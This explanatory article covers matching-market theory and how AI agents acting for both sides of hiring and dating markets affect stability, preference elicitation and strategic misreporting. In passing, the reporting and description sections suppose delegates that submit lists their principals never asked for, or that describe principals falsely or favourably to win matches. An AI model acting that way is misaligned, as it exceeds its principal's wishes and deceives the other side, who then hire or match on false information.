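# Matching markets in which AI agents represent both sides: misreporting, congestion, collusion and faithful delegation

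## What is a matching market, and what changes when AI agents represent both sides?

In a matching market, each party has to choose a partner and be chosen back, so price alone does not settle who gets whom. Examples include hiring, dating, university admission and the placement of new doctors in hospitals. Since 1962, economists have been building a theory of what a good outcome looks like in these markets, which rules lead to one, and when people can safely tell the truth about what they want. The theory assumes that people know their own preferences and speak for themselves. That assumption holds less well when people use AI agents, which are programs built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) that can search, write, rank and sometimes decide for a person or company. In hiring, agents now work for both employers and applicants.

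Matching markets differ from stock exchanges, where price alone determines who trades. In his Nobel lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Market Design* (2012), the economist Alvin Roth pointed out that someone buying 100 shares in New York does not have to apply for them or convince the seller that they would be a suitable owner. The exchange finds a price at which supply equals demand. Stanford University also charges a lot of money, but it keeps tuition low enough that far more people want to attend than it has room for, and then chooses among them. Employers also choose among applicants, sometimes 250 or more, rather than lowering the salary until only one remains, as the economist Judd Kessler notes in a column for Knowledge at Wharton.

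Money still matters in many matching markets, and the difference between the two kinds of market is one of degree. A price that can move freely solves part of the matching problem, because a seller whom two buyers want can raise the price until one of them drops out. Evidence from markets with prices, such as Anthropic's Project Deal, in which AI agents haggled over goods for the company's employees, therefore applies only partly to matching markets. At the other extreme, law or ethics rules out prices altogether. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012), the background paper to the same Nobel prize, gives human organs and places in public schools as examples.

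### Markets with and without a clearinghouse

A mechanism is the set of rules that turns the participants' reports or messages into a matching. In a centralised market, everyone sends a ranked list to a clearinghouse, where a computer applies explicit rules to work out who goes where. American doctors get their first hospital jobs, called residencies, through the National Resident Matching Program. According to NRMP (2026), 48,050 applicants submitted lists that year, hospitals offered 44,344 positions, and the algorithm filled 41,482 of them. New York and Boston assign school places in a similar way, but some school districts set the order in which a school must admit children. Such a school has no preferences of its own to report, so an agent acting for it would have little to do.

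Most hiring and all dating happen without a clearinghouse. People approach each other one at a time and answer when they can. The doctors' market worked like this until the early 1950s, and Roth's account shows what goes wrong. Hospitals competed to make offers first, and by 1940 they were hiring students two years before graduation. Medical schools stopped that in 1945 by withholding transcripts and references until a set date. Hospitals then had to leave their offers open for ten days. A student with an offer from her third choice and a place on the waiting list of her second had good reason to wait the full ten days. Everyone else did too, so the waiting lists did not move until the last afternoon. The rule-makers cut the ten days to eight. By 1950 hospitals were refusing to leave offers open for even twelve hours, and students had to accept or decline on the telephone.

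Good rules of conduct may not be enough to make a market of this kind work. *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (Roth, 2007) describes how American employers used to fill clinical psychology positions by telephone on a single "selection day". They began calling at nine in the morning, and a candidate could hold only one offer at a time, which is nearly the procedure clearinghouses use. But the day ended at four in the afternoon, even if employers still had offers to make. That one difference led to a great deal of strategic behaviour, and the psychologists moved to a clearinghouse in 1999.

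Few markets have a clearinghouse. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a survey by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues of what AI agents might do to markets, attributes this to the long lists that people don't have the patience to write. A clearinghouse needs each person to rank the possible partners, and a platform like Upwork (freelance work) or Tinder (dating) has thousands. These platforms make recommendations instead, and often show everyone the same popular options. An AI agent could in principle write the full list, which would make centralised matching possible in markets that have never had it.

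Even a centralised market starts with a decentralised stage. Hospitals and students rank only those they have met in interviews, so whoever handles the applications and interviews shapes the lists before the matching algorithm runs.

### Stability and strategy-proofness

A matching is stable if nobody has an unacceptable partner, meaning one they like less than having no partner, and no two parties would both rather be with each other than with the partners they have. Economists call two such parties a blocking pair. Gale and Shapley (1962), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, the paper that founded the field, explained why stability matters in practice. If an applicant and a college both prefer each other to what they got, the applicant can ask to transfer and the college can let somebody else go to make room, undoing the official assignment.

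Stability is a modest standard. In one of Gale and Shapley's examples, a set of marriages is stable even though every woman gets her last choice, because every man has his first choice and no man will leave. Stability does keep people participating, however. A doctor who suspects that a better hospital would take her will call it and bypass the clearinghouse. Roth attributes the long success of the residency match to the fact that such calls fail.

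The other property is strategy-proofness. A mechanism is strategy-proof for a participant if that participant can never do better by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others report. Boston's old school assignment system was not strategy-proof. The city tried to give as many families as possible their first choice, and schools' acceptances in each round were final. A family that ranked a popular school first and was rejected could find its second choice already filled by children who had ranked it first. Parents who understood this had good reason to rank a safe school first instead of the one they wanted.

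### Deferred acceptance in a market of four

Gale and Shapley's procedure, deferred acceptance, fixes this by making every acceptance provisional. Each member of one side proposes to their first choice. Each member of the other side holds the best acceptable proposal so far and rejects the rest. Anyone rejected proposes to the next name on their list, and the receivers compare the new proposals with the one they are holding, regardless of which came first. When nobody has a proposal left to make, the receivers accept whatever they hold.

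Take two workers, Ana and Ben, and two firms, X and Y, with one job each. All four would rather be matched with either partner than stay unmatched.

| | First choice | Second choice | Partner when workers propose | Partner when firms propose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | X | Y |
| Ben | Y | X | Y | X |
| Firm X | Ben | Ana | Ana | Ben |
| Firm Y | Ana | Ben | Ben | Ana |

Suppose the workers propose. Ana proposes to X and Ben proposes to Y. Each firm holds the one proposal it receives, so the procedure stops with Ana at X and Ben at Y. This matching is stable because, although Y would rather have Ana and X would rather have Ben, both workers already have their first choice and would not leave.

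If the firms propose instead, X makes an offer to Ben and Y makes one to Ana. Each worker has no other offer, so Ana is matched with Y and Ben with X. Ana would prefer X and Ben would prefer Y, but this matching is also stable because each firm has the worker it wanted most. No other matching is stable, because any other would leave at least one worker and one firm unmatched, and those two would rather have each other than nobody.

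So the same four people with the same wishes can end up in two different stable matchings, depending on who proposes. Gale and Shapley showed that, in general, every proposer does at least as well in the resulting matching as in any other stable one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds that the receivers all agree this matching is the worst stable one for them. The residency match originally used an algorithm equivalent to one in which hospitals propose, but today the applicants propose, as NRMP's *The Matching Algorithm* explains.

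The market of four ends in one round without any rejections. A larger example from the Academy shows the holding and bumping. Three of four medical students apply first to surgery, and the fourth applies to dermatology. Surgery keeps student 3 and rejects students 1 and 2. Student 1 then applies to oncology, and student 2 applies to dermatology. Dermatology has been holding student 4 but prefers student 2, so student 4 is bumped and ends up in paediatrics. When the departments propose instead, student 3 still gets surgery, but the other three students do worse.

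The result is always stable because it cannot contain a blocking pair. If Ana ends up with her third choice, she must have applied to her second choice earlier, and that firm must have rejected her for someone it liked better. Firms only replace an applicant with one they prefer, so at the end that firm still has someone it prefers to Ana.

Proposers can safely be honest for much the same reason. If Ana's first choice rejects her, that does not hurt her chances with her second, who has not finally accepted anybody yet. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for proposers who each want a single partner, but Roth shows that a hospital with several posts to fill can sometimes gain from a false list even when the hospitals propose. Receivers do not have this protection. Roth proved in 1982 that no mechanism that always yields a stable matching can be strategy-proof for everyone, and the market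 of Ana, Ben, X and Y is enough to prove it. Whichever of the two stable matchings the rules select, someone on the side that prefers the other could obtain it with a false report.

### Principals, delegates and the four points of influence

So far Ana has filled in her own list. Suppose an AI agent does it for her. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, and the delegate is the AI agent that states preferences, communicates or accepts offers for the principal. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026), which simulates markets of such delegates, takes its definition of this relationship from a 1973 paper. Economists traditionally worried about an agent who knows what the principal wants but shirks. Shahidi and colleagues treat shirking as one part of a larger problem, because an AI agent has to find out what the principal wants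 before it can comply. Fidelity here means how closely the preferences a delegate acts on match those of its principal.

A delegate can alter the outcome at four points, the first of which is when it learns the principal's preferences. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two ways this can fail. The principal may be unable to put the preferences fully into words, or the agent may misread what the principal did say. Suppose Ben talks mostly about salary, and his delegate wrongly concludes that he prefers X. When the workers propose, both now apply to X, which keeps Ben and rejects Ana, and Ana goes to Y. Both workers lose their first choice because of the mistake by Ben's delegate, even though Ana's delegate did everything right, and both firms are better off. The outcome is also the second of the two stable matchings, so checking for blocking pairs would not reveal the mistake, even with full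 knowledge of everyone's true preferences.

At the next stage, reporting, a delegate may know that Ben prefers Y and still submit a different list, perhaps because Ben told it to game the system or because it devised a strategy he never asked for. The clearinghouse receives the same wrong list as before, but this time asking Ben better questions would not help.

When a delegate describes its principal to the other side, it can change that side's preferences, and the classical guarantees cover very little of this. Suppose the firms propose, so that honest lists match Ana with Y, her second choice. Ana's delegate then describes her so favorably that X ranks her above Ben. X and Y both make her an offer, she keeps X's, and Y turns to Ben. Ana now has her first choice, and every list that reached the clearinghouse was sincere. Strategy-proofness concerns what people report about their own preferences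 and takes their beliefs about each other as given. If the delegate's description was false, X has hired the worker it would have ranked second had it known the truth.

Where there is no clearinghouse, the last point, contacting and accepting partners, matters most. If all four delegates take the first acceptable partner who turns up, the side with the quicker delegates gets its favourite matching. For example, if the workers' delegates are quicker, Ana reaches X and Ben reaches Y. Being quicker has the same effect as having the right to propose in a clearinghouse, except that there are no written preferences for anyone to check.

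### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

Much of what is called AI in hiring is not delegation in this sense. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish advisory agents, which help a person to act, from direct ones, which carry out the task themselves. Onrec's *AI agents are entering recruitment. Where should human judgement begin?* (2026) separates drafting a message from deciding who receives it. The cover-letter generator on the freelance site Freelancer.com only drafts. It changes how workers describe themselves, but the worker still picks the job and the employer still picks the worker. Headline figures tend to blur this distinction. CNN's *AI hiring is here. It’s making companies — and job seekers — miserable* cites a survey in which more than half of organisations used AI to recruit in 2025, and an estimate that a third of ChatGPT's users had used it in a job search, but neither figure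 measures how many let the software make decisions.

Employers have gone further than candidates. LinkedIn sells recruiters an agent called Hiring Assistant, which works out a position's requirements, searches for people who meet them and analyses the applications (Sky TG24, *LinkedIn, arriva Hiring Assistant*, 2026). LinkedIn announced a second version at the end of September 2026, and *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that it is better at personalising its work and at matching candidates to jobs. A Taiwanese news article, *從履歷到2026 AI分身* (張, 2026), adds that recruiters with the assistant review 62% fewer candidate profiles, a figure that presumably comes from LinkedIn. It also cites a survey by the recruitment consultancy Korn Ferry in which 52% of 1,674 heads of talent planned to add autonomous agents to their recruiting teams during 2026. The most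 extreme case in the article is the consulting firm Accenture, which reportedly makes 140,000 hires a year with no human involved between the application and the offer. If that second-hand account is accurate, Accenture has delegated all four points.

Candidates are most likely to meet an employer's agent in an interview. Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, cites a figure from the hiring-software company Greenhouse that about 63% of US applicants have had an interview with an AI system. Such a system gathers information for the employer, but the figure does not show whether it also decides who goes through to the next round.

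On the candidates' side, Walker describes people delegating contact with employers to chatbots programmed to send out applications. TwinCafe, a product from Eightfold AI, describes the candidate to recruiters. According to 張, a job seeker uploads a CV, LinkedIn data and work samples, and gets a link to an AI "twin" that recruiters can question before they meet the person. Neither product accepts a job on a candidate's behalf.

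It is hard to say how many candidates use such things, because the available numbers mostly measure something else. According to figures that Walker takes from the recruiting firm Ashby, recruiters now process roughly 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, but one-click application buttons also push that number up, as does a weak job market. LinkedIn puts applications per applicant 30% above pre-pandemic levels and global hiring 30% below them. According to 張, Greenhouse analysed 19,368 interviews and flagged AI-assisted behaviour in 38.5% of the candidates, but a flag does not prove that a candidate used AI. In a study reported by Cawley (2026), in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they had taken for AI, which reflects recruiters' suspicion and how poorly they can tell the difference.

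None of these surveys covers dating. Tinder and its competitors have long used software to decide whose profile a person sees, but that software belongs to the platform and represents neither person. People have begun to delegate to their own agents on MoltMatch, a dating site where AI agents make approaches on their owners' behalf.

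## Can an agent know what its principal wants in a partner or a job?

An agent that approaches people on MoltMatch has to work out whom its owner would like. It can get this wrong because the owner left something out, in which case better questions would help, or because it misread what the owner did say, in which case it needs a better model. An observer can't tell these mistakes apart from the agent's choice alone. For example, an agent in Project Deal bought its principal a snowboard identical to one the principal already owned, and either mistake could have been the cause.

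How much an agent misses about a person's preferences depends on how many things matter to that person. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so an agent only needs to know how the seller weighs one against the other. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the age of the building and its resale value. Choosing a job or a partner looks much more like buying a house.

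### Searching among noisy copies

*AI Clones and Creations* (Liang, 2026) models a market in which AI "clones" stand in for people, as when an automated recruiter interviews clones of job candidates. Each person is a point in a space with k dimensions, one for each trait that matters to a match. The searcher is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, and everyone else is equally likely to be anywhere inside it. The closer someone is to the searcher, the better the match. A clone is a copy of a person with a random error added to every trait. The errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The searcher has a clone too, so every comparison contains two sets of errors.

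The searcher can meet m random people, see exactly how well each one suits them, and choose the best. Or a platform can compare the searcher's clone with n other clones and pick the closest. Comparing clones takes little compute, so n can be very large.

If people differ in a single trait, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the searcher is at 0, the best of m people is on average 1/(m+1) away. After 17 meetings that is 1/18, or 0.0556. On a platform with an unlimited pool, the software can always find a clone identical to the searcher's, but errors can make two different people's clones coincide. If σ is 0.05, the person behind the matching clone is on average 0.0564 away, so 17 meetings give a closer match on average than any number of clones. All of that 0.0564 comes from error, so it can be reduced only by making the clones more accurate, and it shrinks to zero as the error does.

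The same reasoning works for any number of traits. Meeting more people can bring the searcher's expected distance arbitrarily close to zero, while the errors keep the platform's from falling below a certain level. Some finite number of meetings therefore always gives a smaller expected distance than the platform does. That number may be too large to be practical, since even 17 first dates is a lot.

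When k is large enough, the number falls to two. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so almost everyone is almost as far away as possible. One random person is on average k/(k+1) from the centre, and the closer of two is nearer by k/((2k+1)(k+1)), or roughly 1/(2k). Someone whose clone matches perfectly is also slightly nearer than a random person, but this advantage shrinks faster than 1/k, so it eventually becomes smaller than the advantage of a second meeting. By then the errors have added up over so many traits that a perfect match between clones is hardly any evidence that the people are alike.

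A simulation with 10,000 clones gives these average distances (smaller is better):

| Traits | One random person | Closer of two people met | Best of 10,000 clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.3346 | 0.0551 |
| 10 | 0.9091 | 0.8675 | 0.3664 |
| 100 | 0.9901 | 0.9849 | 0.9818 |
| 150 | 0.9934 | 0.9902 | 0.9903 |
| 1,000 | 0.9990 | 0.9985 | 0.9990 |

The two meetings start to give a better expected match than the clones at about 150 traits. At that point, the second meeting improves the expected match by only 0.003, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. So the theorem is a weak argument for meeting two people, but a much better argument that a huge pool of clones can be nearly useless.

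### What the result depends on

The result depends heavily on an assumption that is easy to miss. The ball's radius stays at 1 however many traits the model includes, so as traits are added, people differ less on each one (the typical spread is about 1/√k). The clone's error on each trait stays at σ, so with enough traits the errors must become much larger than the differences.

The model's formulas give a rough estimate that two meetings overtake an unlimited pool at about 600 traits if σ is 0.05, and at about 25 if σ is 0.22. By then, the error on each trait is slightly larger than the real spread between people on that trait. A pool of 10,000 can fall behind sooner, because with so many traits even its closest clone is not very close to the person. If people differed as much on the hundredth trait as on the first, an unlimited pool would still beat two meetings however many traits there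 were, because every trait of a matching clone would carry some information about the person.

The model also assumes that meetings are free of error. This seems reasonable for finding out whether one enjoys somebody's company, but less so for a job interview, where an employer guesses from an hour's conversation how someone will work for years. The traits also have to be hard to predict from one another. If a few of them predict the rest, the effective number of traits is small and clones do well. The model also rewards similarity, but this matters less, since relabelling the traits to put the preferred values at the centre accommodates someone who wants an opposite.

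Real services usually combine the two methods. Software picks a shortlist, and the person then meets the people on it. The table suggests that this should work very well with ten traits. With very many traits, the people on the shortlist would probably be little better matches than strangers picked at random, and the searcher might as well meet one more stranger instead.

Clones also vary in accuracy, which affects who gets chosen. Suppose there is plenty of data on half the people and little on the other half, but the groups are otherwise alike. If there is also plenty of data on the searcher, the closest clone in a large pool belongs to a data-rich person more than half the time, and that share approaches 100% as the number of traits grows. The searcher gains because an accurate clone is a safer choice, but people with inaccurate clones lose out, even if they would have suited the searcher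 well.

### Written tastes and long lists

The case for delegation starts with how badly people rank long lists. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) recruited 781 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant first described the tasks they liked and disliked, as if advising a friend who would choose for them, and could earn a bonus if the description fitted their later ranking. They then ranked 50 tasks that paid $10 to $20 an hour and took 5 to 45 minutes.

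The rankings were far from complete. Sorting 50 items from a random order takes about 39 moves on average, but the participants' final lists were only about 19 moves from the random order in which the tasks first appeared. Most people had moved their favourites to the top and left the middle of the list mostly unchanged. MBA students who ranked 31 assignments that would decide their course projects did the same, even though the stakes were higher and they had days to do it.

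The descriptions contained preferences that a ranking would hardly reveal. One participant avoided anything to do with animals because an earlier task had shown upsetting material without a warning. Another ruled out tasks that needed a webcam. Rules like these also cover tasks created after the person wrote them. But the agent gets only the rules that a person thought to mention, and someone who had forgotten the animal task would not have mentioned it.

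The researchers used a standard method from economics to turn each description into numbers. They gave a language model the description and had it compare a guaranteed task with a lottery that gives the person's favourite task with probability p and their least favourite otherwise. The task's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the p at which the person would be indifferent between the two. The language model chose the least favourite task from the description, but the favourite came from the participant's own ranking. The agent therefore never had to identify the person's top choice, which is the most important one to get right when few others want it.

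One way to check these values is to count the pairs of tasks that the model and the participant put in opposite orders. They agreed much better than chance, and better still for participants who had made more moves (the correlation between moves and disagreement was −0.38). But even an agent that knew a participant's true preferences would disagree with the list wherever the participant had left tasks in random order. If 30 tasks were left that way, the agent would contradict the list on about half of their 435 pairs.

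Fidelity is generally hard to measure because often nobody, including the principal, has a complete record of what the principal wants. A researcher can compare the agent's choices with the person's rankings, later choices, or satisfaction after a year in the job. An agent could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Past choices might supply some of what a description leaves out, but most people have made few choices of job, and fewer of spouse, for an agent to learn from.

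Rusak and colleagues used later choices as their benchmark. Two days after the ranking, 704 participants came back, saw two or three tasks, and picked the one they preferred without knowing where each came from. The tasks came from three simulated mechanisms:

- In one, participants spend equal budgets of artificial money on chances of getting each task, and the language model's values determine what they buy.
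- In another, they take turns in random order, and each gets the highest remaining task on their own ranked list.
- In the third, each applies for a single task, and a lottery decides who gets it if several apply.

When the simulated competitors wanted different things, participants tended to prefer the task from the single application, which was often their first choice. When many competitors wanted the same things, participants favoured the tasks from the other two mechanisms.

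That is encouraging for delegation, but it does not show that the language model's values work better than the participants' own lists. The two mechanisms that did well under competition differed in their rules as well as their sources of preferences, so a win for either would not show which difference was responsible. In simulations of crowded markets, the mechanism that used the language model produced much higher welfare, but the researchers measured welfare with the same model's values. They acknowledge the risk of circularity and reply that the model agreed closely with participants about the tasks at the top of their lists. The experiment also covers only one side of a matching market, because the tasks had no preferences about who did them.

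Newer work by the same researchers varies the number of options from 10 to 100. According to Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, as the lists grew, people's effort levelled off and their choices became less stable. The written descriptions were much less affected by the longer lists, because an agent can evaluate one more job with almost no extra effort.

An agent can also fill the gaps in a description with what most people want. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can do this by knowing what is popular, without knowing anything about the individual. If 70% of people prefer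 the first life, always guessing the first is right 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree only 58% of the time. In a matching market, a delegate with only that knowledge would send its principal after the partners most other people want.

### When a description is good enough

If agents get better at describing people, a platform could choose matches centrally instead of letting everyone search. *Optimal Matchmaking Strategy in Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Shi, 2023) compares how much communication each approach needs. Its model differs from a pure matching market because customers pay prices that service providers charge, and it assumes that everyone tells the truth.

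Each customer places a value on each provider, and each provider has a cost of serving each customer. A standard questionnaire narrows each value and cost to a range. Shi calls customers' preferences easy to describe if, with high probability, a customer's true value for a provider is close to the top of its range, and providers' preferences easy to describe if the true cost is close to the bottom with high probability. This means that a match that looks good from the questionnaire usually is good.

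A customer may have to contact about 1/d providers before getting a favourable answer, where d is this probability. That means 2 providers if d is 0.5 and 100 if d is 0.01. Customers should therefore do the searching when providers are easy to describe. Airbnb hosts, for example, will take almost any guest who is clean and respectful and pays on time, so guests do the searching. Central matching needs little communication only if both sides are easy to describe, as in carpet cleaning or furniture assembly. If either side has objections that the questionnaire misses, many recommendations fail.

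In markets such as childcare, where neither side is easy to describe, both sides should be able to make the first approach. Shi illustrates this with a market of n customers and n providers in which especially good matches are rare and no questionnaire can predict them. If only customers search, they make at least 0.47n contacts each on average, or 470 when n is 1,000. If providers first approach the few customers they can serve unusually cheaply, the average falls to 1.5.

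A good delegate could help its principal describe preferences that no form could capture. Strange Loop Canon tested part of this idea by simulating customers and contractors who match only if both sides' true values clear a threshold. Matches improved when a language model read free text from the customers instead of a standard form. Central matching also outperformed search once each message required enough attention. Most of the gain came from reading the text well, and follow-up questions added little. However, each customer's preferences consisted of just six weights, so there was much less to describe than in a real person's idea of a good employer.

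That also explains why these results don't contradict Liang's theorem. Clones do very well when few traits matter. With five traits, the best of 10,000 clones in the simulation is 0.17 away on average, compared with 0.76 for the closer of two people met in person. Few traits probably matter for Prolific tasks, which vary in pay, length and type of work. The theorem also compares the agent with a person who judges a few candidates perfectly, whereas Rusak and colleagues compare it with a person who has to rank 50 descriptions. A closer test of the theorem would let participants try two tasks before choosing one, then compare their choice with the agent's.

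None of these studies measures how complicated jobs and partners are, and that remains in dispute. A worker may choose a warehouse shift on pay, hours and distance alone, and a delegate could handle most of that search today. Dating is probably much more complicated, so a delegate there may be more useful for ruling people out on a few firm conditions than for picking the best person.

### When both delegates can be wrong

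In Liang's model, the searcher is matched with whomever the platform picks, and nobody refuses. Even so, representing both people with clones gives worse results than representing only one. In the one-trait example, meeting 17 people beats searching an unlimited pool of clones when the searcher is also represented by a clone. If the searcher could judge the clones directly, it would take 25 meetings.

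The damage is greater when both sides have to consent. If each person would accept one in ten of the people on the other side, independently of whether the interest is returned, both would accept in 100 of 10,000 possible pairs. A delegate that judges correctly 90% of the time would accept 18 of every 100 candidates, and its principal would like only 9 of them. If everyone used such a delegate, the two delegates would both accept in 324 pairs, but both principals would be willing in only 81 of them, so three out of four agreements would be wrong. If the people on one side judged for themselves, there would be 180 agreements and half would be right.

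Principals who meet before committing can reject the 243 bad matches, though many of their meetings will be wasted. They cannot recover the 19 good pairs that the delegates turned down, because those people never meet. If the delegates have the power to accept matches, the principals may also be bound to the bad ones.

Errors that look harmless on their own can also combine to do harm in a clearinghouse. Suppose the workers propose in the earlier example with Ana, Ben and firms X and Y. If Ana's delegate wrongly thinks she would refuse X, she gets the job at Y and Ben gets the one at X, so everyone is still matched. If instead Y's delegate wrongly thinks Y would refuse Ana, nothing changes, because Ana gets X without applying to Y. But if both delegates make their mistakes, Ana applies only to Y, Y rejects her, and Ben takes the job there. Ana and X are left unmatched, although each would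 gladly have had the other. They are a blocking pair that the clearinghouse cannot detect, because Ana's list rules X out. A test of Y's delegate alone, with every other list correct, would have found no harm.

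## When does it pay to misreport preferences?

Both delegates in that example ruled out an acceptable partner by mistake. A delegate could also do this on purpose, because someone who refuses a second choice sometimes gets a first choice instead. Economists call this strategy truncation. It is the simplest way to misreport preferences to a matching mechanism, and often the most effective.

### Why no stable mechanism is safe for everyone

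The market of four has two stable matchings. The workers' favourite puts Ana at X and Ben at Y, and the firms' favourite puts Ana at Y and Ben at X. Suppose a mechanism picks the workers' favourite. X can then report that it would hire only Ben. X now claims to prefer an empty post to Ana, so no matching that pairs them is stable on the reported lists. A matching that leaves X's post empty isn't stable either. If Ben had no job, he and X would take each other. If Ben were at Y, Ana would have no job and would prefer Y, and Y would prefer her to Ben. Only the firms' favourite is still stable, so the mechanism has to choose it, and both firms get their first choice.

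If the mechanism picks the stable matching that the firms prefer instead, Ana can do the same thing by accepting only X. The only stable matching then gives both workers their first choice. Tossing a coin between the two matchings doesn't help, because X or Ana could still misreport and turn an even chance of a first choice into a certainty. So no mechanism that always produces a stable matching can be strategy-proof for both sides.

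Roth (1982) proved this in *The Economics of Matching*, using a market with three participants on each side. Nobody there may stay unmatched, so truncation is impossible and the liar reorders a list instead. Roth also showed that honesty is easy to obtain if stability doesn't matter. For example, Ana can pick either firm and Ben gets the other, regardless of what the firms want. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, but in other markets it may give a firm a worker it likes less than one who would gladly join it.

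When the workers propose, a firm never benefits from misstating its first choice, because it can do no better than to keep that worker if he applies. X still ranks Ben first in its successful lie. Roth proved that no stable mechanism can guarantee the same for everyone's second choice, or for any lower choice.

X's lie also helps X only if Ben would accept X. Suppose Ben would accept only Y. X turns Ana away, she applies to Y, and Y drops Ben for her. Ben and X both end up unmatched, whereas X would have had Ana if it had been honest. The lie gives Y its first choice, Ana, whether or not Ben would accept X, though Y did nothing to bring this about.

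Suppose X values Ben at 1, an empty post at 0, and Ana somewhere in between. If X knows everything except whether Ben would take its job, it gets Ana for certain by reporting honestly, while truncating its list gets it Ben with some probability and otherwise leaves the post empty. X does better on average by truncating if that probability is greater than Ana's value. If Ana is worth 0.8, X has to be more than 80% sure that Ben would accept. A firm that hires without a clearinghouse makes much the same bet when it turns down a good applicant and waits for a better one.

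The loss may not be final. Ana would still rather work for X than for Y, and X would rather have her than nobody, so X can call her unless something binds her to Y. Coles and Shorrer (2013), in *Optimal Truncation in Matching Markets*, note that an organised second round, such as the one the American residency match runs for people left over from the main match, makes truncation less risky and could therefore encourage it. Delegates that can resume a search with almost no effort would presumably have the same effect.

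### What the proposing side can rely on

Proposers don't have to make this calculation, because deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for them. Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved this in 1981, and Roth gave another proof a year later.

Roth's proof assumes a market with equal numbers of workers and firms in which everyone finds everyone on the other side acceptable. Suppose the workers propose and Ana can tell a lie that leaves her at least as well off as honesty does. She could get the same firm by ranking it first, so only lies of this form need checking. Such a lie can't hurt any other worker. A worker could lose the firm he gets under honesty only if someone new applied there, and that person would already have had to lose her own firm, so nobody can be the first to lose one.

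The last proposal in the honest run goes to a firm that nobody had approached before, since otherwise the firm would have to reject someone and the procedure would continue. When Ana lies, no worker does worse, so no worker goes further down a list, and that firm still receives a proposal only from the same worker. That worker's match is therefore unchanged. Roth works backwards through the earlier proposals in the same way until he reaches the one that gave Ana her honest match, which is also unchanged. Ana therefore gains nothing by lying, though her lie may help other workers, which matters for collusion.

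The guarantee doesn't cover employers with several posts, and *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem* (Roth, 1985) proves that no other stable mechanism protects them either. Such employers can also lie about how many posts they have. *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets* (Kojima and Pathak, 2009) quotes a New York official describing the city's old school assignment system, in which a school with room for 100 children might declare 40 places and fill the other 60 privately. A hiring agent could hide vacancies in the same way.

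Proposers can also gain by misreporting if the other side rewards applicants for ranking it highly. *Reciprocal Preferences in Matching Markets* (Opitz and Schwaiger, 2023) describes universities that give a bonus to students who put them near the top, or accept only those students, which gives applicants a reason to overstate their interest. Strategy-proofness in the residency match therefore depends on hospitals ranking an applicant without regard to where she ranks them. The theorem covers only the submitted list, so Ana might still gain if her delegate tells every firm that it is her first choice and the firms believe it.

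### How much a liar needs to know

Coles and Shorrer show that if a receiver knows everyone's list, its best lie is to cut its own list just below the best partner it could have in any stable matching. The receiver ends up with nobody if it cuts too much, and cutting too little changes nothing.

A receiver needs very little computation to find where to cut its list. *Marriage, Honesty, and Stability*, by Immorlica and Mahdian, gives a procedure that finds all of a receiver's stable partners in a single run of proposals. In the market of four, the workers propose until Ana is at X and Ben is at Y. X records Ana's name and rejects her. She applies to Y, Y drops Ben, and Ben applies to X, which records his name and rejects him too. Ben has no firm left to try, so the procedure stops. X now knows that it can get Ben, and it does so by cutting its list below his name.

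The procedure can't make more proposals than there are entries on the proposers' lists. If 10,000 workers each rank 10,000 firms, it makes at most 100 million proposals, which an ordinary computer could process quickly. Software can also find good misreports where the rules forbid truncation. Immorlica and Mahdian credit Sethuraman and colleagues with an optimal cheating algorithm for markets where everyone must submit a complete list.

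So what receivers mainly lack is knowledge of other people's lists, but a receiver who knows almost nothing can still gain by misreporting. Alvin Roth and Uriel Rothblum proved in 1999 that if a receiver has no information that distinguishes one proposer from another, some truncation (cutting names off the bottom of the list) does at least as well as any other lie. Truncation doesn't require knowing how particular proposers will behave, while swapping two names helps only a receiver who knows this about those two.

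Coles and Shorrer illustrate this with two participants on each side and random lists. Two stable matchings exist only one time in eight, so there is usually nothing to gain from misreporting. Suppose a receiver values its first choice at 10, its second at 1 and being unmatched at 0. It gets 6.625 on average by reporting honestly and 7.5 by accepting only its first choice, although the second strategy leaves it unmatched a quarter of the time. Misreporting is better here because the second choice is worth so little; if it were worth more than about 3.3, honesty would be better.

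Receivers can gain much more from truncating their lists in larger markets of this kind. With N participants on each side and complete random lists, an honest receiver gets, on average, a partner ranked about N/log N (natural logarithm), while its best stable partner is ranked about log N. For N = 10,000, those ranks are roughly 1,086th and 9th. If everyone else is honest and the receiver cares equally about each step in rank, the share of its list that it should cut approaches 100% as N grows.

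Coles and Shorrer simulated such a market with 10,000 on each side and found that the best truncation raised a receiver's payoff by roughly 10%. The payoff counts places from the bottom of the list, so an honest receiver already scores about 8,900 out of 10,000. By the same formulas, perfect knowledge of everyone's list would raise the payoff by only about 12%. A receiver could therefore get most of the possible gain without knowing anyone else's list, because a delegate could easily find a good truncation by simulating random markets.

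If all the receivers reason this way, each has less to gain from shortening its own list. In a simulated market with 30 participants on each side, the receivers' strategies settle when each lists only 14 names. They do better than if they had all been honest, mostly because the other receivers also shorten their lists. The proposers do worse, and fewer matches form.

A receiver should truncate its preference list less if it is risk-averse or thinks that the other receivers share its tastes. If all receivers rank the proposers identically, there is only one stable matching, in which the most popular proposer gets its favourite receiver, the next most popular gets its favourite among those left, and so on. No single receiver can then get a better match by lying.

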